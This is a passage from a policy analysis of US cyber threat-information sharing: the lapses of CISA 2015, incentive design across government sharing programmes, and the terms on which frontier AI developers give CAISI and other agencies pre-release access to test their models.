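| 1 October to 11 November 2025 | Lapsed | 6 weeks |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force | 11 weeks |
| 31 January to 2 February 2026 | Lapsed | A few days |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force | 34 weeks |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force | 10 weeks |

Before the first lapse, Emily Park, a Democratic staff member on the Senate homeland security committee, suggested at an event that the flow of threat information might fall by 80 to 90%. She hedged the estimate with "roughly", "potentially" and "maybe". Amy Shuart of the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives of large companies, expected legal risk to shut down most private sharing. CyberScoop reported at the time that Park's estimate was higher than most and that some people rejected the idea of a catastrophe.

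Others then repeated Park's figure without her caveats. The law firm Goodwin (2025) wrote that "some analysts and political staffers" estimated an 80% reduction. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was still quoting the 80 to 90% estimate in March 2026, four months after the six-week lapse had ended (CNAS, 2026). The estimate was a guess made before the lapse began, so it should not be treated as a measurement.

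The one claim of a measured collapse in sharing comes from CyberScoop's *CISA’s expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), an opinion article by Michael Centrella, head of public policy at the security company SecurityScorecard. Centrella wrote that the number of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70%, and that several sharing centres were sending alerts 24 to 48 hours late. He attributed the 70% figure to "preliminary data" from industry groups and federal partners, but did not name them or say which weeks they compared.

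Nick Andersen, who led CISA's cybersecurity division, gave a very different account about a month into the lapse. He told reporters that information sharing was "holding steady right now," according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He gave no figures either. He was asking for a ten-year renewal, so he had a reason to stress any damage, but he also credited the continued cooperation to CISA's reputation, which he had an interest in defending. His statement is probably the better evidence on what reached CISA, since he ran the division that received it.

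Even a real fall of 70% would not show that most companies had stopped sharing. One security platform supplied more than 80% of the indicators in AIS in 2024, so a decision by its lawyers to stop sharing could have caused the fall Park predicted while every other member carried on as before. The government shutdown also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the lapse. Federal agencies appeared to be sending out less information during those weeks, perhaps partly because of the shutdown.

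The most believable reports describe slower sharing during the lapse. Before it, company lawyers generally knew that their colleagues were sharing threat information but did not check each item. Two weeks in, security staff were consulting lawyers much more often, according to industry sources in Axios' *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (2025). Some large security firms, including CrowdStrike, promised to keep sharing quickly, though. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) reports that the security chief of Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing centre, noticed that companies were less willing to share critical information with the federal government. The commentary argues for a permanent law, but it still concluded that sharing had slowed without collapsing.

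Michael Daniel had warned in 2025 that uncertainty would reduce sharing, so his later assessment is stronger evidence than most. He said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that he had not seen "too much change" by October 2026. He thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting or expanding their sharing. The second lapse was probably too short to show any effect.

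Sharing survived partly because it was still legal. The law firm Morrison Foerster told clients in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) that they could continue, but with more care and more legal advice. Most state privacy laws make exceptions for preventing or responding to security incidents, although California's exception is narrower. Companies could also still rely on the 2014 antitrust statement. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, advised companies to consider suspending only the sharing that might break another law and that no exception covered.

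Companies could also reasonably expect the protections to return. The White House and leading members of both parties wanted to renew them, and a bill introduced in the second week of the lapse would have protected companies retroactively. A firm might well take a small legal risk for six weeks but refuse to take it for ten years. The lapses therefore suggest that established sharers can manage briefly without protection, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if Congress abolished it.

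### The dispute over renewal

Nearly everyone involved in the dispute says the protections should continue. The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate homeland security committee. Paul accuses the agency CISA of pressing social media companies to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Former leaders of the agency deny this.

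Paul will support a long-term renewal only if Congress also adopts an amendment that he says would "prevent the government from trying to restrict speech". He told Roll Call that the amendment would make it illegal for the government to send the FBI to threaten a social media company. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, calls Paul the obstacle to renewal and accuses him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials.

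The Trump administration agrees with much of Paul's criticism of the agency and says it has already cracked down on the work he objects to, but it wants the law renewed without conditions. Paul's position still has some logic, since a later administration could resume that work, and the need to renew a popular law gives him leverage to prohibit it. But his condition is unrelated to how well the law's protections work, so the stalemate is not evidence that Congress has lost confidence in them.

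Industry has campaigned to renew the law for another ten years. A coalition of 52 organisations asked Congress for renewal in May 2025. On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees, asking them to put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill. They argued that AI has shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack, so defenders need to share information faster. The House version of the bill contains the extension but the Senate version does not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). These groups know their members' concerns well, but they also have an interest in renewal because their members receive the immunity.

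Supporters of renewal disagree about how long it should last. An expiry date forces Congress to review the law, and a shorter term would let Congress see how the Act works alongside newer rules on reporting cyber incidents. Daniel favours a medium-term renewal, to give Congress time to extend the Act to new kinds of information, such as signs of "distillation" attacks, in which someone copies an AI model's abilities by training another model on its answers. CNAS would prefer a permanent law because it thinks the expiry dates have created uncertainty without reliably leading to reform.

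The House introduced another stopgap on 8 December 2026, three days before the Act was due to expire. Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*, reports that the stopgap would fund the government until 19 March and also extend the Act. A longer renewal should become more likely in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Senator Maggie Hassan is expected to replace Paul as chair. Hassan co-sponsored one of Peters's bills to extend the Act to 2035.

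### What short renewals do to a company's routines

A company can share a single urgent warning whatever the state of the law, but sharing every day takes more preparation. The company has to connect its systems, agree rules for removing personal data, train its analysts and persuade its lawyers to approve the whole process in advance rather than each indicator separately. It has to do most of this work at the start, and the benefits take time to make up for it.

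Suppose the preparation costs $60,000, and sharing is then worth $2,000 a month to the company after running costs. The company breaks even after 30 months. With ten years of guaranteed protection, it would end up $180,000 ahead. If Congress guarantees only ten weeks, the company can count on recovering less than $5,000 before its lawyers might tell it to stop. It may still go ahead if it expects Congress to keep renewing the law, but it then takes the risk that Congress won't, as well as the risk that sharing is worth less than expected.

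A company that built its system years ago has already spent the $60,000, so it earns $2,000 for every month it continues. It can also pause during a lapse and start again afterwards. Short renewals should therefore deter newcomers more than they drive out existing sharers, which is the pattern Daniel thought he might be seeing. Figures for 2025 and 2026 could test this, but the inspector general's published membership counts stop at 2024.

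Anything a company shared properly while the Act was in force stays protected after it expires, so a lapse does not expose years of old records to lawsuits. Only what the company shares after expiry is at risk. But it still needs a plan for stopping its sharing or putting every item through legal review, and it has to revisit that plan before each deadline. After the first revival, which lasted 11 weeks, Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to prepare for another lapse.

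A newcomer also has to consider whether AIS will survive. The Congressional Research Service thinks the technical system could continue without the Act, because the Department of Homeland Security began developing it under other powers. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA told the inspector general it would consider closing AIS if the Act expired and the agency received far fewer indicators. A company could therefore spend $60,000 connecting to AIS, only for CISA to close it before Congress renews the law.

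## What cyber programmes gave back, and which ones kept their members

Legal protection makes sharing less risky but gives companies no positive reason to share. Several US cyber programmes tried to provide one by offering members secret intelligence, free analysis or regular contact with government experts. Two of the six programmes compared here grew for many years. The Defense Department's voluntary programme for its contractors went from 16 members in 2008 to about 1,300 in 2026, although fewer than 2% of eligible companies have joined. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's sharing centre, had 68 members in 2004 and several thousand a decade later, according to its testimony to Congress. A Defense Department pilot built around classified warnings lost five of its first 17 companies, and CISA closed the pilot's successor in 2023.

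### Six programmes compared

The programmes below offered more than the feed of indicators that every AIS member receives. A blank cell means the figure is missing, not zero.

| Programme | Who may join | What members hand over | What they get back | Members | Eligible companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program (Defense Department) | Contractors whose systems handle sensitive defence information | Voluntary reports; in some cases firewall logs | Threat reports, free analysis, meetings with analysts | 16 (2008); 176 (2016); about 1,000 (2024); 1,300 (2026) | 2,650 (2012); 8,500 (2015); 12,000 (2022); 80,000 (2024) |
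| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (CISA, closed 2023) | Critical infrastructure companies, later any US organisation | Network traffic, for an approved provider to scan | Blocking of attacks that match government indicators, some of them classified | 40 (2014) | |
| Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program (CISA) | Industry sharing centres and "mature" infrastructure companies | Indicators | Bulletins, meetings with analysts, security clearances | | |
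| Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (Energy Department) | Electricity, oil and gas companies | Data from a device at the edge of their network | Reports on threats found in the data | | |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (CISA) | Government bodies and companies | Threat information | Joint planning, warnings, contact with analysts | | |
| FS-ISAC (run by the financial industry) | Financial companies | Threat information | Warnings from other members and from government | 68 (2004); several thousand (about 2014) | |

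### Free analysis for defence contractors

The Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3) handles the contractor programme's daily work. A member company that receives a suspicious email attachment can upload it to DC3 and get an automated analysis in less than 15 minutes, according to the Government Accountability Office's review *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). If the file is part of a new attack, DC3 can warn the other members without naming the company.

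Members can also send DC3 their firewall logs. DC3 scores the traffic against government and public threat data and automatically blocks the worst of it. *Securing the Defense Ecosystem*, a set of 2026 slides by Terry Kalka, who directs the part of DC3 that works with industry, reports 46,000 blocked threats a month. The slides also list 1,260 threat reports and 131,000 indicators sent out in fiscal year 2025, and more than 110,000 hours of free forensic and malware analysis since the programme began.

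Kalka reports that 95% of DC3's threat data is not available commercially. If so, members would struggle to buy a substitute, but this is the programme's own figure. According to the slides, a related scheme for finding weaknesses in contractors' systems saved about $1.3 billion in 2025. This figure deserves less trust. It roughly equals the 128 weaknesses the scheme helped to fix multiplied by $10.22 million, the average cost of a data breach. That calculation would assume that every weakness would otherwise have led to a breach.

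Taking part is cheap. In a rule that widened eligibility, the Department of Defense (2024) estimated that a voluntary report takes two hours and costs a company about $218 in staff time. It assumed each member would send five a year, for about $1,100 in total. Sending someone to four day-long meetings would cost more than three times as much. These are planning assumptions, so they don't show how many reports members actually send.

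Membership has grown throughout the programme's life. It started with 16 companies in 2008, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade site. Defense Daily's *Defense Firms Flocking To DoD Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Program* (2016) put the total at 176, plus 220 subsidiaries that some of those members had brought in. There were about 1,000 members by early 2024 and 1,300 by May 2026, according to Host's *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (2026). The department doesn't publish how many members leave, so net growth could hide departures, but there is no sign of a collapse like that of AIS.

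The participation rate is low, and it depends heavily on who counts as eligible. It rose from about 2% of eligible contractors in 2016 to about 8% by early 2024. The department then dropped its security clearance requirement, which raised the number of eligible contractors from 12,000 to as many as 80,000. The programme's 1,300 members are 1.6% of 80,000.

The department's forecast for the wider programme was far too high. The department expected 1,780 members in the first year after the change, 2,580 in the second and 8,000 by the ninth. Two years after the rule took effect, the programme had gained roughly 300 members instead of the forecast 1,600. The department had assumed that contractors without clearances would join at about the same rate as those with them. DC3 also paused admissions, which must explain some of the shortfall. Host called the pause brief but gave no dates, so we can't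 tell how much of the shortfall it explains.

### Did the benefits bring them in?

The programme's early rules favoured large, capable firms. In 2012 a contractor could join only if it held a clearance, could store classified material safely and had an account for secure communications. A company that met these requirements probably had a good security team already, and might have joined any programme that brought it closer to its main customer. The department removed the storage and communications requirements in 2015, and membership grew more than fivefold between 2016 and 2024.

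Some evidence suggests that smaller firms wanted the benefits too. Applications rose from 80 in 2016 to 266 in 2022, and the share from ineligible contractors rose from 10% to 45%. Ineligible applications therefore grew from about 8 to about 120, while eligible applications roughly doubled, from about 72 to 146. Much of the growth in demand came from firms that the rules kept out.

There was no rush to join when the department let those firms in, though, which suggests that benefits alone don't decide who joins. From the figures, I think the free services help to keep members, while a firm's size and skill have a lot to do with whether it applies. Nobody has tested this by comparing similar firms that did and did not receive the offer.

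### Classified warnings

Governments often learn about attacks from secret sources, so classified warnings seem an obvious benefit to offer. The Defense Department tried this in a pilot with 17 contractors. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied signatures, patterns that identify malicious code. Internet providers held these and scanned the contractors' traffic for matches, and the contractors paid for the service.

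The signatures caught little. Only two of the 52 incidents detected during the test run came to light through NSA data, according to Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012). A Carnegie Mellon University study commissioned by the department found that the signatures were "stale when deployed" in the early stages. The Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* adds that the service could particularly help companies with weaker defences. Large contractors with good security teams may therefore have been paying for warnings they hardly needed.

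Five of the 17 companies withdrew, as did one of the internet providers. A Pentagon spokesman said the companies had moved their resources to "other corporate priorities", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012). A second Nextgov article, *Pentagon’s cyber pilot dropout rate signals trouble ahead* (2012), attributed the departures to the burden of taking part. Four of the five were considering returning to a modified version, and the department was also planning to let companies get the signatures directly from the government. This suggests they objected more to the price or the set-up than to the idea of secret warnings.

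The Department of Homeland Security took over the scheme in 2013 as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services and was ordered to extend it to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. A year later it had reached three. DHS OIG's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) reported 40 participating organisations and only two working providers. Another 22 organisations had signed agreements to become providers or to use the indicators on their own networks, and 60 had expressed interest. Most of the 22 lacked the required security, and vetting could take eight months.

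Low membership was therefore partly a supply problem. Providers had to pay for secure facilities before they could sell the service, and they had little reason to do so without more customers. Yet the department relied on providers to find those customers. Agreements were signed well before the service was delivered, and the government was partly responsible for the delay.

The indicators that providers received were also disappointing. The department sent 50 to 60 of them three times a week, and its analysts had to review each one by hand. One provider complained that some were redundant and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. A company gains nothing from receiving an indicator through a secret channel if it can get the same one from a commercial feed.

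CISA later opened the service to any US organisation, public or private, according to its *Detection and Prevention*. The number of classified indicators it shared this way rose from 1,347 in 2019 to 13,163 in 2020, then fell to 2,315 in 2023. CISA officials told GAO that they had stopped adding new classified indicators during the pandemic, so the 2023 figure may consist of older material. The agency shut the service in December 2023. The DHS Office of Inspector General reported that CISA had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their results justified.

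Security clearances have lasted longer. A clearance lets a named employee read or hear classified information, for instance at a briefing about a foreign hacking group. The Department of Homeland Security had 1,845 active clearances for people in the private sector in 2019, 1,906 in 2020, 1,819 in 2023 and 1,991 in 2024. The number rose in 2024 even though CISA shared no classified indicators that year, so companies evidently had other uses for clearances. One company may have several cleared employees, so these figures don't show how many companies took part.

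CISA considers the number of clearances sufficient, but many of its partners still want more secret information, or want it in a usable form. GAO interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, and 13 of the 21 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as an obstacle. The Defense Department shared no classified indicators with companies in 2023 or 2024, according to the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, yet its contractor programme did not shrink. Classified context may help attract some members, but a steady supply of classified indicators does not seem necessary to keep them.

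### Rewards that only contributors get

A benefit that every member receives can attract members without giving any of them a reason to contribute. This was the problem in the earlier hypothetical example, where an indicator cost $5,000 to send and was worth $100 to each member.

Now suppose the programme sends indicators only to members that contribute one. If 99 members already contribute, the next one pays $5,000 to contribute and gets $10,000 of benefit from 100 indicators, including its own. It would get nothing if it didn't contribute, so it does. If only 29 members already contribute, the next one would pay $5,000 for $3,000 of benefit, so it stays out.

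Contributing is worthwhile only when a programme has more than 50 contributors. Past that point the group tends to grow, but with fewer, contributors drop out and the programme can fail completely. Restricting the benefits therefore works only if the programme can get past 50 contributors.

The government can help by adding information of its own. If this is worth $3,000 to each contributor, the break-even point falls to 20 companies. If it is worth $6,000, even the first company gains by contributing. But this works only if the government reserves the information for contributors. If it gives the same $3,000 of information to everyone, members get it whether or not they contribute, so it gives them no added reason to do so.

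In general, a member gains from contributing when *kb* + *g* is greater than *c*. Here *k* is the number of contributors including itself, *b* is the value of each indicator to a member, *g* is the value of what the government gives only to contributors, and *c* is the cost of contributing. Lowering the cost also greatly reduces the number of contributors needed. At the Defense Department's estimate of $218 a report, three would be enough even without government information.

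Analysing a member's own data creates this kind of reward without any rule about who deserves it. One example is the Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, which is managed by the electricity industry's own sharing centre. A utility agrees to host a device at the edge of its network that collects information about suspicious traffic. Analysts, with help from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, compare the data with the department's intelligence, and reports go back to the industry.

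A utility without the device may still hear about a threat from others, but nobody can tell it what was in its own traffic. The device also removes most of the work of contributing, because staff decide once to install it and then don't have to choose whether to write up each attack. Without member counts, we can't tell whether this design brought utilities in or whether the programme mostly attracted large ones that could manage the equipment.

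The Defense Department's firewall service gives a rough idea of how many members accept such an offer. DC3 analyses logs from more than 350 firewalls, and the programme has about 1,300 members. If each firewall belonged to a different company, about 27% of members would be contributing data this way. Some companies probably have several, so the true share is likely to be lower, but it could still be well above the 4% of AIS members that contributed in 2018. Model testing is similar, since a developer has to submit a model to get a test report on it.

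Restricting benefits to contributors has drawbacks, however. A small hospital that can't format an indicator would lose the warnings it needs most, and an attacker who gets into the hospital's systems may use them to reach other organisations. Members might also send something worthless to qualify. A programme can avoid the worst of these problems by giving urgent warnings to everyone and reserving extras, such as forensic help, for contributors. The Defense Department's programme comes close to this. It encourages members to share but doesn't require it, and those that send files or logs get more back.

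### Small groups, peer pressure and fees

People who meet regularly can reward and punish one another in ways that an automated feed doesn't allow. If 15 analysts hold a call every month, they soon notice who never shares anything. They may then hold back their best information from that person or stop returning their calls.

CISA's Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program relies on direct contact between government and industry analysts. DHS's *Critical Infrastructure and Key Resources Cyber Information Sharing and Collaboration Program* (2014), an official fact sheet, describes technical calls between these analysts and exchanges where they can discuss classified material. A company joins by signing a research agreement, and in return it can get access to the department's cyber operations floor and security clearances up to one of the highest levels.

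The programme also hides the source of each submission, because news of an attack could damage a company's business. Anonymity makes contributing safer, but it weakens peer pressure, since other members can't tell who sent what. The Defense Department's programme also keeps contributors anonymous unless they agree otherwise, and Kalka told Host that this had built trust. That programme's members include direct competitors, so safety may well matter more to them than recognition. A programme can offer some safety and some recognition if members submit data anonymously but meet in person.

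It is hard to judge how well the CISA programme worked. Defense Daily's *Based on Rough Metrics, DHS Believes Cyber Security Info Sharing Program Going Well* reports an official's belief, based on rough metrics, that more companies were joining and submitting information. The programme's collection of indicators roughly halved between 2023 and 2024, to 6,151, while the AIS public collection grew almost tenfold. But the programme's collection also includes CISA's own bulletins, so the fall doesn't show that members lost interest. The fact sheet says the programme wanted "mature" owners and operators, so it selected capable firms from the start.

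The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA launched in August 2021, brings companies and agencies together to plan for and respond to attacks. Its first big test came that December, when attackers began to exploit Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software. Federal members collected indicators from companies and passed them on. Cooperation is unusually easy to get in an emergency like this, because almost every company is at risk and needs answers at once, so the response to Log4Shell is weak evidence of who contributes at quieter times.

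Twenty of the 21 officials GAO interviewed said strong relationships helped sharing. This was their opinion, not a measured effect, and eight of the 21 also complained that relationships were too limited. The Department of Agriculture pointed out that its sector runs from family farms to conglomerates, and that many businesses therefore have no direct contact with the department. Trusted groups are hard to extend to thousands of companies, but this is much less of a problem with about six frontier developers.

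Some centres are run by industry, such as FS-ISAC in finance, and GAO found that many of these charge for membership. The fee pays for analysts, who can produce useful warnings even when members send little. It also discourages companies from joining if they don't expect to use the service. But it does not solve free-riding, because a bank can pay its dues and never report an attack, and paying may even make it feel that it has done its share.

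Fees also make a centre's members unrepresentative of the rest of the industry. Treasury officials praised their relationship with the financial sector's centre, but told GAO they struggled to build close ties with every company in the sector. A large bank can afford both the fee and the staff to act on a warning. If such a bank shares a lot, this may be because the centre encouraged it to, or because it had more to share.

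### Contracts that leave less choice

The Defense Department gets some of its information through mandatory reporting. Most of its contracts contain a clause that requires the contractor to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and to keep copies of the affected systems' data for 90 days in case the department asks for them. Up to 80,000 companies may be subject to this clause. A company that ignores it breaks its contract with what may be its largest customer.

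DC3 receives and uses these compulsory reports as well as the voluntary ones, which probably helps explain why its warnings are worth having. The Defense Department could avoid the cycle of few contributors and poor data that hurt AIS, since contractors had to report serious incidents whether or not they had joined. There are no public figures on how much of DC3's output depends on compulsory reports.

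The department's leverage over its contractors has not led many of them to join, though. The clause doesn't require them to join the voluntary programme, and more than 98% of those eligible have stayed out. Some may have joined to please the department, but so few have joined that any such pressure must be weak. The clause secured a minimum of information from every contractor, and the voluntary programme added details that the clause doesn't cover, such as failed attacks.

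Other agencies also combine voluntary and compulsory schemes. GAO found that the Energy Department, the Department of Health and Human Services, the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard all collect some mandatory incident reports. Some utilities in the Energy Department's programme therefore have a legal duty to report, and their cooperation doesn't prove what a purely voluntary scheme would achieve.

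### Sending information and hearing nothing

A common worry about all these programmes is that information goes into the government and nothing comes out. Kalka seemed to have this in mind when he assured contractors that they would not have a DC3 tool put on their network and then "never hear from us again".

He told them that DC3 wanted to work with them as a partner. No survey shows how many companies have sent something in and had no reply.

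GAO's interviews show that government and industry see the problem differently. Nine of the 14 federal agencies complained that companies shared too little voluntarily. None of the seven outside bodies, which mostly represented industry, named that as a problem. Four of the seven complained that the information they received was not useful enough to act on, and three that it came too late. Seven bodies are a small sample, and each side was inclined to blame the other. But if companies think they get little back, asking them to share more is unlikely to achieve much.

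Agencies sometimes find it hard to respond promptly to a company's report. They may be using it in a secret investigation that they cannot discuss, or may need weeks to check it by hand. Quick automated answers partly solve this problem. A contractor that uploads a suspicious file and learns within 15 minutes what it does has received something useful, even if DC3 never tells it who sent the file.

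## Which AI developers have agreed to give access, and on what terms

Five frontier developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta had not signed by late June 2026, and no outlet seems to have reported a signature since. The agreements are unpublished, but officials have described their main terms.

Two other documents are easy to confuse with these agreements. The June 2026 order led to an early-access framework, which the White House has kept secret. Six companies signed a safety commitment in September 2026, but it relies on auditors the companies hire and gives government testers no access.

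### From pledges to agreements

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from seven US companies that were meant to make AI products safe before release, according to the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023). These were general promises about safety and testing, and did not commit any company to give a model to a government agency.

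The first US agreements to give access came in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the body that later became CAISI. The next came on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. NIST did not explain what had changed, so it is unclear which of the 2024 terms still apply.

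The renegotiation is a mildly encouraging sign for future participation. Both developers stayed in their agreements through a change of president and a change in the testing body's name and priorities.

Less than a week after the May announcement, the Commerce Department removed it from its website. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The agreements seem to have continued anyway. In late June, the South Korean outlet Herald Business, citing a New York Times report, reported that all five companies had submitted their latest models to CAISI.

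### What the CAISI agreements cover

NIST's announcement of 5 May gives the best public description of the terms, which cover testing before public release, assessment after release, and joint research. Assessment after release is useful because developers often change a model or its safeguards once customers have it, and users find weaknesses that testers missed.

The agreements concern national security, though NIST does not list the "national security-related capabilities and risks" it refers to. NIST also expects the work to help the government understand how American AI compares with that of other countries, so a developer that signs is helping with intelligence about the industry as well as with safety tests. Nothing in the announcement suggests that CAISI looks at matters such as bias or consumer protection.

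Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Some tests would be hard to run elsewhere because they may require secret information, for example to check whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct.

Evaluators from other parts of government can join CAISI's staff in evaluating a model. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. This gives CAISI expertise that it would struggle to hire. It also means that a developer that signs with CAISI, a small office, may be giving people from several larger ones access to its model.

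In return, the developer gets information about its model that it can use to improve the product. NIST calls these improvements "voluntary", so CAISI apparently cannot require developers to fix the problems it finds. The developer also gets a main government contact for testing commercial AI, a role the commerce secretary gave to CAISI.

Only developers that submit something get results, as with the Defense Department's free analysis for contractors. The results may be less useful to the largest developers, which have skilled testers of their own.

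Developers could also gain public credit from taking part, but the government has made that harder. In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relied on a Wall Street Journal report. During the pause, developers whose models do well can't point customers to a new CAISI report. The pause may make signing more attractive to some companies, because CAISI won't publicly report it if their models do badly, but it also makes the tests less useful to everyone else.

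### What the announcement leaves out

NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" government evaluation. This wording could describe a requirement to submit every major model or a much weaker commitment that lets a company submit one when it chooses. The announcement does not list the models covered or set a minimum number of days or level of access. It also does not explain whether a developer can refuse to provide a version without safeguards, or how it can withdraw.

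The agreements may not settle these points either. NIST says they were drafted to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. That flexibility is useful, since a fixed list of tests from 2024 would be badly out of date by now. But it probably means that developers who sign are agreeing to allow testing in general, and that much still has to be negotiated for each model, including which tests are run and when.

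### Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and open-weight developers

Meta is the best-documented case of a developer that has not signed. The Next Web's *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement. Officials had been pressing the company by email. The account rests on anonymous sources, and Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails said. Meta had already unveiled its latest model, Muse Spark, so the agreements did not cover at least one current model from a major developer.

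Meta and CAISI may have been close to a deal. The title of Hale (2026) quotes someone saying "We hope to sign the agreement soon". If Meta did sign over the summer, neither the company nor CAISI seems to have publicised it. A forecaster should probably assume that Meta has not signed, but allow a fair chance that it has.

Neither Amazon nor Nvidia was in NIST's announcement or among the five companies that Herald Business listed. If Meta really was the only major developer without an agreement, then either these two have unannounced agreements or the reporters did not count them as major developers. The second seems more likely, because both are better known for selling computing power and chips than for their own frontier models, but there is no firm evidence either way.

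Similarly, no major developer of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is publicly known to have agreed to US testing before release, though some may have done so privately. CAISI can test these models after release without an agreement, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test them beforehand. Testing matters most before release because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are public, whereas a company that finds a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can restrict access or withdraw it.

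### What Britain has

UK AISI's agreements are also difficult to count. At least two developers have given the institute access. OpenAI has described its work with it, and Anthropic gave it a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. Other developers have not necessarily refused, and the terms for these two are no clearer than those of the American agreements.

Britain's position under the June 2026 order is uncertain too. The order provides for "trusted partners" to receive some models early, but nobody has said publicly whether a foreign government can be one. The British government did not respond when asked, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). If Britain qualified only as a trusted partner, the US government could have a model for up to 30 days before British testers saw it. Developers could still give UK AISI access separately.

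### The June 2026 order

President Trump's June 2026 order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for government access to models. The order itself did not give the government access to any model. The details are in the Federal Register.

A developer first asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies use a classified set of tests to assess the model's hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is covered, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

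The NSA director's power to decide is limited in practice because agencies normally can't test an unreleased model unless its developer provides it. If a developer never asks for a decision, the director may never make one. The threshold is set through a classified process, so it is hard for developers to judge in advance whether their models meet it. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but only "as appropriate".

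If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order does not define them, but giving them early access is partly meant to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might use covered models to defend themselves.

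Some reports, including *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), have described the 30 days as a period before public release. On that reading, government access could start much later than the order allows. For example, if a developer plans to give a model to several banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the order would let government testers have it from 1 September, 30 days before the banks and 61 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, testers would first get the model on 2 October, a day after the banks.

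The order doesn't explain what happens when a developer skips the partner stage and releases a model straight to the public. The window would presumably be counted back from the public launch. The 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave access for two days would still comply with the order's wording.

The order provides for protection of confidential information and intellectual property, and for limits on how the government may use and disclose what it receives. A developer could not enforce these protections through the order alone, because its final section rules out any right to sue the government over it. Enforceable protection would have to come from a contract or another law.

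Lawyers at WilmerHale expect the terms to need careful negotiation. The firm's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* lists what is still undecided: what material the developer provides, how the government handles trade secrets and model weights, how long access lasts, and whether infrastructure operators, as well as agencies, receive the model. These are most of the terms that would determine how thorough a test could be.

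NIST had said a month before the order that the CAISI agreements supported testing in classified environments, so the law firm's view that the order adds classified evaluation is only partly right. The larger changes are that the NSA director decides which models are covered, and that hacking ability is the only criterion. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreement.

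Developers may therefore deal with two sets of testers. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent body, NIST, only a consulting role. It isn't publicly known whether a CAISI test would satisfy the new framework or a developer would have to submit the same model twice.

### The ban on licensing

The order's section on frontier models ends with a clause that the section can't be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so agencies can't use it to block a release. WilmerHale's lawyers point out that a developer that takes part still controls its release date. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order, stresses the same clause.

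But the clause limits only its own section, and the government has other powers. In the same month, it placed export controls, which restrict supply to foreigners, on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Forlini, this effectively took the models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen their security. Developers deciding whether to volunteer a model know that the same could happen to them.

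The pressure on developers could also become more routine. WilmerHale expects that the framework's provisions may become part of government purchasing standards and contracts. Refusing might then be expensive for a developer that sells to federal agencies, although no law would require it to take part.

### The draft that Trump rejected

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May, with technology executives attending, but cancelled the event hours beforehand. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to PBS. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns.

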